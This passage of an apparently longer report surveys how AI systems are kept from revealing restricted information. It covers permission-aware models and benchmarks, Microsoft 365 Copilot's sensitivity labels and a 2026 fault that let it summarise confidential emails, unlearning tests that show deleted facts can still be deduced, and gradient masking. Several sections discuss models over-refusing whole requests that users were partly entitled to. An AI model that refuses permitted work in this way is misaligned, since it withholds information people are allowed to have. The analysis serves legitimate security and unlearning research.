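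Both activation methods rely on the finding that different permissions produce different clusters of activations. However, *Chain-of-Authorization* reports that the activations for permitted and forbidden requests overlapped heavily in the original Llama model, and separated only after training, once the model had written out its decision. The clusters may therefore reflect which role the prompt mentions, rather than whether that role is allowed to have the answer.

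### A budget summary that contains salaries

Suppose the company's engineering manager is allowed to see the department's budget but not payroll, and asks for a budget summary. The file lists £300,000 for cloud services, £100,000 for equipment and £600,000 for salaries, with a total of £1 million. The model would over-refuse if it rejected the whole request, and leak payroll data if it included the salary line.

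To answer correctly, the system has to divide the request into parts and match each part to a protected class. It can then report the spending on cloud services and equipment. The manager might otherwise mistake £400,000 for the whole budget, so the system should also state that the summary is incomplete, unless even the existence of the missing item is secret.

If the answer includes the total, the manager can subtract the other two figures and get £600,000. The company owns the data, so it has to decide whether payroll covers only individual salaries or combined figures as well. A combined figure may be harmless for a team of eight but would reveal the exact salary in a team of one.

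The databases built by Klisura and colleagues can't test this kind of answer, because a request with even one forbidden column counts as entirely forbidden. A model that refused the manager's whole request would be marked correct, so the over-refusal figures don't count this failure. Chain-of-Authorization has the same limitation, since its training data pairs any missing permission with a full refusal. The AAAC paper acknowledges that overlapping permissions and answers that combine information from several departments may cause problems.

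OrgAccess, a benchmark that Debdeep Sanyal and colleagues released in 2025, does include partial access. The model must grant a request in full, grant part of it or reject it when several organisational rules apply at once. In the tests by Klisura and colleagues, partial access was correct when the user met all the core conditions but only some of the rules on collaboration or location.

They tested GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt and with a two-step pipeline. The overall score is the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions:

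| Difficulty | Single prompt: overall | Single prompt: partial access | Two steps: overall | Two steps: partial access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.288 | 0.029 | 0.379 | 0.122 |
| Medium | 0.230 | 0.045 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Hard | 0.195 | 0.039 | 0.253 | 0.063 |

Random guessing would score about 0.33 overall if the three decisions were equally common. With a single prompt, the model never correctly granted full access at the medium or hard levels, so its F1 score for that decision was zero there. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise when a partial answer is due, because the test doesn't check whether it can write one.

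Permit comes closest to producing such answers. In one example, a user asks for a patient's name, age, address and other details. At the lowest permission level, the model gives no personal information. The next level adds age, gender and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the highest adds the address and telephone number. The highest-level answer respects the permissions, but it leaves out the ID number, which the user had asked for and was allowed to see, and it presents a suspected lesion as a diagnosis.

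### A learned rule or an external check

A learned rule can handle material that isn't organized into columns, such as a paragraph that mentions both a project's cost and an engineer's salary. It can also save time. Klisura and colleagues simulated a database assistant that retries failed queries up to three times. Over 2,000 requests, checking permissions first cut the number of model calls from 5,168 to 2,734 and the average wait from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. They argue that this makes permission awareness useful even when the database makes the final access decision.

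There is less evidence that learned rules are easy to extend. Changing a policy in a prompt takes only a text edit, but longer policies caused more errors. AAAC can add a department without training, though someone has to supply labelled examples and recalibrate the thresholds. Permit needs only about 1,000 new numbers for another permission level, but its experiments used roughly 3,000 questions and answers per level. Almheiri and colleagues didn't test adding or changing roles after training. The BIRD results also suggest that a model trained on one set of databases and policies may perform poorly on another.

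An external check is more predictable. PostgreSQL, the database software whose permission system Klisura and colleagues used, can reject any query that reads the salary column, however the user words the request. An administrator can read the rule, change it and check a log to see why a query failed. Chain-of-Authorization also leaves a readable record, but the same model writes the record and the answer, and an auditor would have to check that the model identified the required permission correctly.

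For the budget summary, the safest arrangement is for the model to divide the request into separate queries and the database to permit or refuse each one. The model would then write the summary from only the permitted figures. A mistake in dividing the request could make the answer incomplete, but it couldn't expose a salary the model never received. The database would still need a rule for totals.

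This arrangement doesn't work if the salaries are already in the model's weights or in a document that the manager is allowed to open. Redaction could remove them from the document, but only where software or a person had found them. Sun and colleagues recommend adding Permit to existing access controls in such cases rather than replacing them, because it offers no formal guarantee against leaks.

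## Microsoft 365 Copilot: sensitivity labels on documents

An external check can protect ordinary documents as well as databases if the model is not trained on the documents and receives them only through retrieval. This is the most common commercial arrangement.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way. Office365ITPros, a site for system administrators, reports in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) that Copilot had 15 million paid seats in early 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that NHS England would roll it out to 505,000 clinicians and support staff.

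### From the question to the answer

Suppose the company's finance director asks Copilot how the merger is going. Copilot searches the company's emails and stored documents for relevant material. According to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Changes Names for Sensitivity Label Permissions* (2024), it searches as the signed-in user, so it retrieves only what she may open. If an engineer without access to the merger papers asks the same question, the model never receives them.

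Copilot then checks whether a label or policy restricts what it may do with each item. Text that passes both checks goes into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from it. The director sees the answer with links to the source files and the strictest label on any of them.

### What a label does

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email, such as "General" or "Confidential". Microsoft describes it as a way to identify sensitive data and attach protection that stays with the content. Each customer's administrators define the labels and rank them by priority. An author can choose a label, or software can apply one automatically. In 2025, Microsoft began letting the owner of a document library set a default label for every unprotected Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF file in it. The protected class is therefore a list of documents, some of them included only because of where somebody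 saved them.

A label's name has no effect on its own. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" even when no Copilot rule applies to that label. The company has to connect the label to one of two mechanisms.

A sensitivity label can encrypt a document and set usage rights for it. The VIEW right lets a person read the document, and EXTRACT lets them copy text from it. Copilot can summarise an encrypted file only if the user has both rights. An email marked "Do Not Forward", for example, doesn't give its recipients EXTRACT.

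The other is a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about what software may do with certain content. An administrator can write one that stops Copilot from summarising anything labelled "Confidential", whether or not the label encrypts it. Microsoft's documentation gives these outcomes:

| Item | What Copilot does |
|---|---|
| The user may not open it | Leaves it out |
| The user may open it, and nothing else restricts it | Summarises it |
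| A label encrypts it, and the user has VIEW and EXTRACT | Summarises it and shows the label |
| A label encrypts it, and the user has only VIEW | May give a link, but no summary |
| A DLP policy covers its label | May give a link, but no summary |
| It has Double Key Encryption, meant for the most sensitive data | Leaves it out |

A DLP policy of this kind keeps documents from Copilot, whoever is asking. If it covers the merger papers, even the finance director can't get a summary of them from Copilot. This resembles an over-refusal, but a mild one, since she can follow the link and read the papers herself.

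The link can also reveal sensitive information. Bertram lists citations and file titles among the things that still get through a DLP policy, and a reader can learn a good deal from a title such as "Engineering redundancies, March". Companies can choose a stricter setting for documents open in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. According to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026), this setting now blocks every feature that analyses a labelled file's content, whereas it used to block only some.

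The checks are weaker in group conversations. Channel Agent, a related assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else who can read the reply. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could summarise a file that some channel members aren't allowed to open. Bhatt and colleagues described the same problem with Alice's reply to Bob. To address this, Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off. DLP policies can't stop Channel Agent from summarising labelled files.

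### Whether a new document inherits the label

When Copilot drafts new content from labeled documents, the content takes the highest-priority label among its sources, along with that label's protection settings. For example, a board note drafted from a "Highly Confidential" merger paper and a "General" press release becomes "Highly Confidential". The inherited label replaces a lower-priority label that the user chose by hand, but not a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the label, such as when the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

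Copilot in Word has inherited sensitivity labels from source documents since early 2024. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that a release on 1 July 2026 extended inheritance to the files that Copilot generates. Kusenberg, an IT consultant, tested this with papers about a fictional acquisition. He asked for a Word report without choosing a label, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential".

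Copilot bases the label on where the information came from and doesn't judge the new text, so the label can be too strict or too lenient. One harmless sentence from a "Highly Confidential" file puts the strictest label on a whole report, while a summary of an unlabelled salary list gets no label. The rule also doesn't raise the label when several documents that are harmless individually reveal a secret together.

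A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site, where companies store shared files, doesn't pass to the items inside it. If Copilot summarises channel messages from a team labelled "Confidential", the summary won't show that label, according to Microsoft's documentation.

### The confidential emails of early 2026

In January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that their DLP policies should have excluded. In a service notice of 3 February (CW1226324), quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". The fault let Copilot pick up messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. It appears not to have affected other folders.

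The first customer report came on 21 January. Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, treats this as the day the fault began, but the fault may be older. TechInformed found that the public copies of the notice don't give the date the defect entered the software, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails processed. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a repair, which it expected to finish by the 24th. It later told Knutsson that it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide. John's Fortune article, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026), also reports that Microsoft acknowledged the error and said it had addressed it.

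Microsoft says nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because people's drafts and sent messages are their own. A notice about the fault appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS told the BBC that the emails had remained visible only to the people who wrote them and that no patient data had been exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

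On the known facts, this wasn't a leak from one person to another. Microsoft also told Knutsson that its "data protection policies remained intact", which overstates the protection, because the policies were still in place but Copilot wasn't applying them to two folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent replies often include the thread below them, so the affected messages may also have contained other people's words. A user could have pasted a summary into a document for colleagues without realising that it came from confidential mail, though no report shows that this happened.

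Encryption probably wouldn't have helped. The person who encrypts a message always keeps the EXTRACT right, so for emails that users had encrypted themselves, only the DLP policy could have stopped Copilot.

Office365ITPros tested the policy after the fix reached its own systems. The tester sent an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictional Project Bunny and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The policy worked, but the reply confirmed that a confidential email about the project existed. Office365ITPros also considers Sent Items an obvious folder to test before release.

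The fault shows that a conventional check can fail as badly as a learned one, though in a different way. The models that Klisura and colleagues tested made scattered mistakes that nobody could fully predict, whereas this fault affected only two folders and Microsoft could fix it for everyone without retraining a model.

### Files that are open to too many people

Copilot can also reveal a sensitive file even when every check works. John describes a comedy sketch in which an employee, Brenda, asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she prepare for her job to end in February. This could happen in a real company if the employee already had permission to open the plan.

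Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a typical cause of oversharing. Someone shares a site containing personnel files with "Everyone except external users", and nobody notices because employees would have to go looking for it. Copilot can find such a file as soon as someone asks a related question, though it doesn't give anyone new access. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that permission systems had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees. His argument holds despite his commercial interest, because one question to Copilot now replaces hours of searching.

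An investigator can help find the cause by asking whether the employee could have opened the file without Copilot and whether a rule forbade Copilot to use it. In Brenda's case, the employee could have opened the file and no rule forbade Copilot to use it, so the company needs to change who may open the file. The employee could also have opened the emails in Sent Items, but a rule forbade Copilot to use them, so Microsoft had to repair its software. If an employee couldn't have opened the file without Copilot, the permission check itself has failed, which is the clearest kind of leak.

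As with the copied password, whether Brenda's case counts as a leak depends on whether the company chose to protect particular restricted files or all knowledge of its redundancy plans.

No independent organisation appears to have measured how common such files are. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites an estimate by Concentric AI, which sells data security software, that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation is open to too many people. The figure doesn't show how many employees could open each file or whether any did. Microsoft calls the problem the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot, but it also sells tools to fix it.

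Some anecdotal evidence comes from people with no commercial interest. Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* includes an account by a patient safety manager who panicked on discovering that Copilot could access confidential files. The manager may have been entitled to open those files, so the account is better evidence of poor guidance than of excessive access.

Microsoft offers several remedies. According to Microsoft, a weekly scan checks an organisation's 100 most active sites for overshared files. It will probably miss a forgotten site unless an administrator runs a wider scan. Administrators can also hide a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing who may open it. This makes its files mostly as hard to find as they were before, but Brenda could still read the plan if she came across it. A stronger control restricts access to a named group, so that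 even people with an old sharing link can't open the site unless they belong to the group.

Labels don't protect sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans to address this for Cowork, another of its AI tools, by excluding files and emails that its software has already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. The protected class would then depend partly on a classifier, which can miss sensitive files or block harmless ones.

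### What retrieval gains and what it can't do

Retrieval makes it easy to withdraw access. If the finance director leaves the merger team, an administrator removes her permission, and her Copilot searches skip the papers once the change takes effect. If the model had been trained on those papers, the company might have to retrain it to withdraw her access. She can still open any summaries she has already saved, because those are separate documents with their own permissions.

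Retrieval also leaves a record of sources. Microsoft's audit log shows when and where someone used Copilot, which items it accessed and what labels they had. An investigator could use the log to find the file from which Brenda learned about her job. The log doesn't contain the wording of questions or answers, so finding that requires a separate search tool. It also doesn't record when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript.

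Retrieval can't easily provide a skill learned from a large body of data. Suppose the company's lawyers want help predicting which contract terms a supplier will accept. The pattern may be spread across thousands of old contracts, with no single document that states it. Copilot can retrieve a few relevant contracts for the model to reason about, but the model won't have learned from the rest. House style is a less clear-cut case, since a capable model can imitate a few good examples. A company that wants the model to learn from all its contracts has to train it on them, and then it again has to decide who may use the trained model.

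## Protected facts that can be worked out from unprotected ones

Every method described so far protects the items an owner has designated. A user may still be able to work out a protected fact from others that nobody designated, as the engineering manager could by subtracting two budget lines from the total. Removing the protected fact from a model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the facts that imply it remain.

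Wu, Yadav and colleagues built a test for this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody could deduce it from the facts left in the model, and superficially unlearned if the model has lost only the fact itself.

### The deductive closure of what remains

The test represents a model's knowledge as a set of facts, K, and a set of rules, R, for deriving new facts from them. One rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is K plus every fact that can be derived from it by applying the rules one or more times. A program computes the closure by applying the rules, adding the new facts, and repeating until no new facts appear.

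If U is the set of facts that a developer removes, K \ U is what remains. A protected fact k is safe under this definition if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, the protected fact must not lie in the closure of what remains.

Suppose a model has learned that Ana is Ben's grandmother, that Ana is Carla's mother, and that Carla is Ben's mother. The owner protects only the first fact, and a developer removes it. That fact is still in the closure because it can be derived from the other two. The developer must therefore also remove one of those, though neither was designated as protected. A user entitled to that fact then loses access to it, much as in an over-refusal.

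Suppose the model has also learned that Dan is Ben's full brother and that Ana is Dan's grandmother. Full brothers have the same grandmothers, so these two facts also imply the protected one. The developer has to remove three of the five facts: the protected one, one of the two that involve Carla, and one of the two that involve Dan. There are four ways to choose them.

Routes can also share a fact. If Eva, who is Ana's daughter and Carla's full sister, replaces Dan in the example, the two facts about her imply that Ana is Carla's mother. Removing "Carla is Ben's mother" blocks both routes, so a developer has to remove only two facts, including the protected one. A developer who instead removes "Ana is Carla's mother" must also remove one of the facts about Eva, for a total of three.

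Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if putting any of its facts back would make the protected fact deducible again. Both solutions in Eva's case are minimal, although one is larger. A copied secret, like the password in the test tools, is the simplest case, since no rule is needed to deduce it from the second copy.

### Removing one fact about a fictional family

Wu and colleagues wanted to use real facts but found the available databases too incomplete. In some cases, a database listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. They invented 100 people instead, much as TOFU uses invented authors. The data set, EDU-RELAT, has 400 facts about family relationships across four generations, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about families.

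They fine-tuned four models on these facts: GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, with about 1.5 and 1.3 billion weights, and the larger Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so that each step makes the target fact less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the fact's probability, but eases off as the model moves away from a fixed copy of the original. It is a relative of the DPO method used in SudoLM.
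- Task vector trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact, notes how each weight changed, and moves the original weights the other way. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.52 and the strength is set to 5, the new weight is 0.40.
- Who's Harry Potter, named after an attempt to make a model forget the novels, also trains such a copy. It leaves the original weights alone and penalises the words that the copy finds more probable than the original does.

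Methods are scored on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. In the version with only Ana, Ben and Carla, a method that removed just the protected fact would have a recall of 50%. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

Finding the best-matching minimal set is computationally hard, so Wu and colleagues generated several minimal sets instead. Their program randomly picks one fact to remove from each combination that implies the target, does the same for every fact it picks, and then puts back any it didn't need to remove. For more than half the facts, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Protecting a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

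The table shows the average accuracy once a method had reached a recall of at least 80%:

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, removing one fact made the model lose roughly 160 others. When Wu and colleagues instead required the model to keep at least 80% of its other facts, gradient ascent removed 75% of a minimal set from Llama2-7B and 73% from Llama3-8B. Gradient ascent easily removed the target fact alone, with little loss.

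The damage was mainly to related facts. At 80% recall, gradient ascent left the Llama models with more than 80% of the facts about birth and work but only about 60% of the family relationships. Who's Harry Potter did badly because it penalises only words that became more probable in the overtrained copy. Other words keep their original probabilities at any strength setting, so the method stopped removing facts before it reached a high recall.

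A recall of 80% is also more lenient than the definition of deep unlearning, which requires 100%. Unless a method removes every fact in at least one minimal set, the protected fact can still be worked out from the facts that remain.

However, the methods were at a disadvantage because each received only the target fact, with no rules and no list of supporting facts, so any supporting fact it removed was a side effect. It isn't surprising that the methods removed unrelated facts too. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Llama models did better because larger models better capture how facts connect. That may be right, but for gradient ascent and NPO they also trained the Llama models at half the learning rate, which could account for some of the difference.

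The experiment checks whether the model can still state each fact when asked directly, then uses the rules, rather than the model, to make the deduction. It therefore shows that someone could deduce the secret, but not how often a model would do so unprompted.

### Linked facts about the real world

Most real inferences are less certain than those in a family tree. Someone who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably the chief executive, but no rule guarantees it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and replaces the fixed rules with a judge.

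They used YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of 200 target facts, they followed chains of linked facts up to three steps long and checked which of those facts the model still held with reasonable confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly those facts supported the target. The effectiveness score is the proportional fall in this rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 scores 0.6.

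Across five unlearning methods and two models, counting the linked facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still associated the architects with Brookfield Office Properties, and associated that company with ownership of the building, and the judge inferred the forgotten fact from these links. These facts don't prove who designed the building, so a test limited to strict rules would probably have missed the connection.

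Some models with high scores had lost far too much other knowledge. On Llama 3 8B, a method called SCRUB scored 0.96 on the usual test and 0.66 with linked facts included, but only 14.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. NPO with a LoRA adapter achieved a better balance, scoring 0.69 and 0.59 on the same tests while leaving 93.6% of those answers unchanged.

Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. But the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, so a low rating doesn't mean a fact is safe.

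*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives unlearning methods a list of supporting facts to remove, which they lacked in the EDU-RELAT test. The system searches the model for routes to the protected fact, meaning sets of facts that might imply it, and discards any that don't. It then finds the sets of facts whose removal would break every known route, and picks the one in which the model's total confidence is lowest. For example, if the protected fact were that Ana is Ben's grandmother, and the model were 90% confident that Ana is Carla's mother and 60% confident that Carla is Ben's mother, the system would remove the fact about Carla and Ben.

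The experiments used 100 facts about Harry Potter characters and two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The unlearning method combines NPO with ordinary training on facts the model should keep. The score in this table measures how far unlearning weakened the routes to a target, with a maximum of 1.

| What the developer removed | Qwen: routes weakened | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: routes weakened | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
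|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Protected facts and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Protected facts and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The cut clearly improves the trade-off on Qwen with this method, but the other four methods tested there are less favourable to it. With those four, 75% to 78% of neighbouring answers stayed the same. On Gemma, many routes remained usable.

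Like the 80% threshold on EDU-RELAT, these scores can overstate the protection. They are averages over routes, so a fact with nine routes closed and one open could score 0.9 and still be deducible. The cut also covers only the routes the search found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, compared with 2,794 in a reference set built from the novels. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of protected facts on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more of the routes to the added facts.

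Using the model's confidence as the cost is convenient, but it doesn't reflect which facts people need. A school might need to know who Ben's mother is but not who Carla's is. An owner could supply its own costs if it knew which facts its users relied on.

The result of a test also depends on which inferences it includes. *GONE* (2026) tests chains of facts, such as a film's director and then the director's country, and also asks questions in reverse. A model that can no longer name a country's capital may still name the country when given the capital. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds aliases and equivalent descriptions, so a fact about a person doesn't count as removed if the model can still recall it when given the person's nickname. Each added type of inference increases the number of facts that may have to be removed. An owner who can't trace the ways a protected fact can be inferred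 could remove the whole subject, but this would also remove the harmless facts in it.

### Databases and state secrets

Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed. A multilevel database stores information at several levels of secrecy and shows each user only the levels they are cleared for. Chen's *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* explains that conventional access control stops people from opening sensitive data directly but not from inferring it from data that isn't sensitive. Thuraisingham's *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* proposed giving the database a program that could reason from its contents.

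Even in a database, where every fact has a known place, it is hard to find the ways that protected facts can be inferred from unprotected ones. According to UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, methods at the time looked for dependencies in the database's design, such as a job grade that determines a salary. The stored data can create other dependencies. For example, if a team has only one member, the team's total pay is that person's salary.

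What a user can deduce also depends on what they already know, as Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues point out. Suppose the company publishes the combined pay of a two-person team as £110,000. An outsider learns only that neither person earns more than that, but each member of the team can subtract her own salary and get her colleague's. If P stands for a user's prior knowledge, the condition for protection becomes

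k ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ P, R)

In the family example, a user may have read in a wedding announcement that Ana is Carla's mother. Removing that fact from the model would achieve nothing for that user, and the developer would have to remove "Carla is Ben's mother" instead. Removing only one of the two facts won't work for every user, so the developer would have to remove both.

A related problem is aggregation, where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. Ashby, Jajodia and Smith's *NCSC Technical Report* treats both problems together in guidance for people who build and evaluate secure databases. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs US national security secrets, allows an agency to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a connection that itself meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not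 already reveal.

The rule on compilations predates the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from the previous order and reports that the Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. The 2009 order appears to be still in force. NASA's regulation on compilations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), still cited it as authority in May 2025, and no new order seems to have replaced it by October 2026.

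The family example meets the second condition, since neither fact about Carla reveals the grandmother alone. An agency can classify the document that joins the two facts and leave each fact public elsewhere, but a model trained on both has already joined them, so the developer has to remove one. Some classification specialists would treat documents the same way, arguing that if a combination reveals a secret, the agency should have classified some of the items.

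Separate adapters could partly imitate the compilation rule if each fact had its own adapter and no user were cleared for both. Two colleagues cleared for different adapters could still tell each other the facts.

### Making a deduction costly

An owner might object that this standard is too strict, since almost any secret can be deduced from other facts, and that it may be enough to make the deduction so laborious that few people will bother. Wei and colleagues' definition could accommodate this view. They count a fact e as unlearned if f(G, e) ≤ γ, where G is what the model still knows, f measures how strongly a particular judge can infer e from G, and γ is a limit the owner sets. An owner who sets γ above zero accepts some risk that e can still be inferred.

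The reply is reasonable, and in practice owners may have little choice. But f measures how well the facts support a conclusion, not how much work it takes to reach it. Someone might need a month in an archive to find two public records that identify Ana with certainty, but only a minute to find a weak hint. A standard based on effort would have to measure the time, money and skill needed, as well as how sure the person could be of the conclusion.

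It would also need a comparison with how easily someone could work out the fact without the model. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a guide based on a 1992 article, advises classifying only information that an agency can keep from an adversary, because secrecy has drawbacks of its own. If anyone can find Ben's grandmother in a public register in ten minutes, removing facts from a model until the same deduction takes an hour protects nobody. The model's shortcut matters a great deal, however, if searching the register takes a week.

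The owner should consider how much effort the most capable person they want to stop would need to work out a protected fact by the easiest route. That person may also have an AI system to do the reasoning, so the effort needed will fall as such systems improve, even if the protected model never changes. Copilot has already made badly shared files easier to find in the same way.

It is difficult to test what a model can work out without affecting the result. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach it what it had lost. A tester who supplies "Carla is Ben's mother" and then asks about Ana is partly measuring the effect of that hint. Other tests rely on accidental patterns in the data, so published results may make unlearning look better or worse than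 it is. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and take account of the task people will use the model for.

How hard a protected fact must be to deduce depends on how long it has to stay secret. For the company's merger, a deduction that takes three months may be hard enough, because the merger will be announced first. A patient's diagnosis may need protection for life, and an owner who relies on the difficulty of deducing it would have to measure that difficulty again as the tools for deduction improve.

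## Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

An owner who removes a whole subject doesn't have to find every fact from which a protected one could be deduced, but still needs a way to decide which text belongs to that subject. With billions of words of training text, a program has to do the sorting, and it makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method for coping with those mistakes. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The owner here is the model's developer, and the protected class in the main test is biology, as classified by Wikipedia's topic-sorting software.

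SGTM builds on gradient routing, an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a program calculates a number for each weight, called a gradient, that shows which way and how strongly to change the weight to predict the text better. In gradient routing, the developer decides in advance which weights each kind of text may change.

### Giving biology its own weights

Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and a few feed-forward hidden units in every layer. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each of the 16 layers of their Wikipedia model. Based on those dimensions, the reserved heads and units contain about 4.2 million of the model's 254 million weights, or less than 2%.

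The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Text | While the model predicts the next word | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are on | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights are off | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights are on | All weights |

Take an article about frogs that carries the biology label. The whole model predicts each word, and the program calculates a gradient for every weight as usual. It then replaces the gradients of the ordinary weights with zero, so the article changes only the reserved part:

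update = (∇θ_reserved, 0)

When training on an article labelled as history, the program turns off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This removes any knowledge stored only in those weights, rather than just withholding it.

The 2024 version of gradient routing blocks the training signal earlier, as it passes back through the units. This distorts the gradients of other weights and lets biology text change some weights that stay in the model. In the Wikipedia test, a model trained with that version ended at roughly the level that a model trained on data from a simple filter had reached after 20% of its training.

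### Where unlabelled biology goes

Most of the articles the classifier gets wrong end up in the unlabelled group. For example, an article on antibiotics might count as medicine but explain how bacteria build their cell walls. An ordinary model trained on filtered data would still learn this biology from the article. With SGTM, much of it seems to go into the reserved weights, although nothing in the training method forces it there.

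Researchers call this absorption. Once labelled articles have trained the reserved units on cells, those units probably respond strongly to any text about cells. A weight's gradient depends partly on how active its unit is, so the most active units change most. The reserved units also predict some of the text correctly, which leaves less error for the ordinary weights to reduce.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring gradients on unlabelled text. Protected text changed the reserved weights much more than other text did. But it changed the ordinary weights almost as much as other text did, even though those weights seemed to gain little protected knowledge. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but the evidence that absorption happens is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

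### A test with Spanish stories

Measuring absorption requires a protected class whose members can be identified without doubt, so Shilov and colleagues began with Spanish. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to translate TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million weights on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens, and tried to remove Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

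When 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. That percentage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, in tests from 8 to 64 million weights.

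SGTM made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training with English about as good as a model trained with a 99% effective filter had reached after 80% of its training. A filter that caught every Spanish story removed Spanish as well as SGTM did and damaged English less. SGTM is therefore useful only when the labels are incomplete, which they nearly always are.

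Languages are also easier to separate than school subjects. Spanish stories are full of words that never appear in English ones, whereas biology shares much of its vocabulary with medicine and chemistry.

### Biology and its neighbours

For the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's software scores each article against 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each one to its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labelled a random 10% of the other articles as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled.

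The experiment compared SGTM with two data filters. The narrow filter removed only the biology articles. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain biology.

The table shows how much of the normal training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article equally well. A lower figure is better for biology, and a higher one is better for other subjects.

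| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
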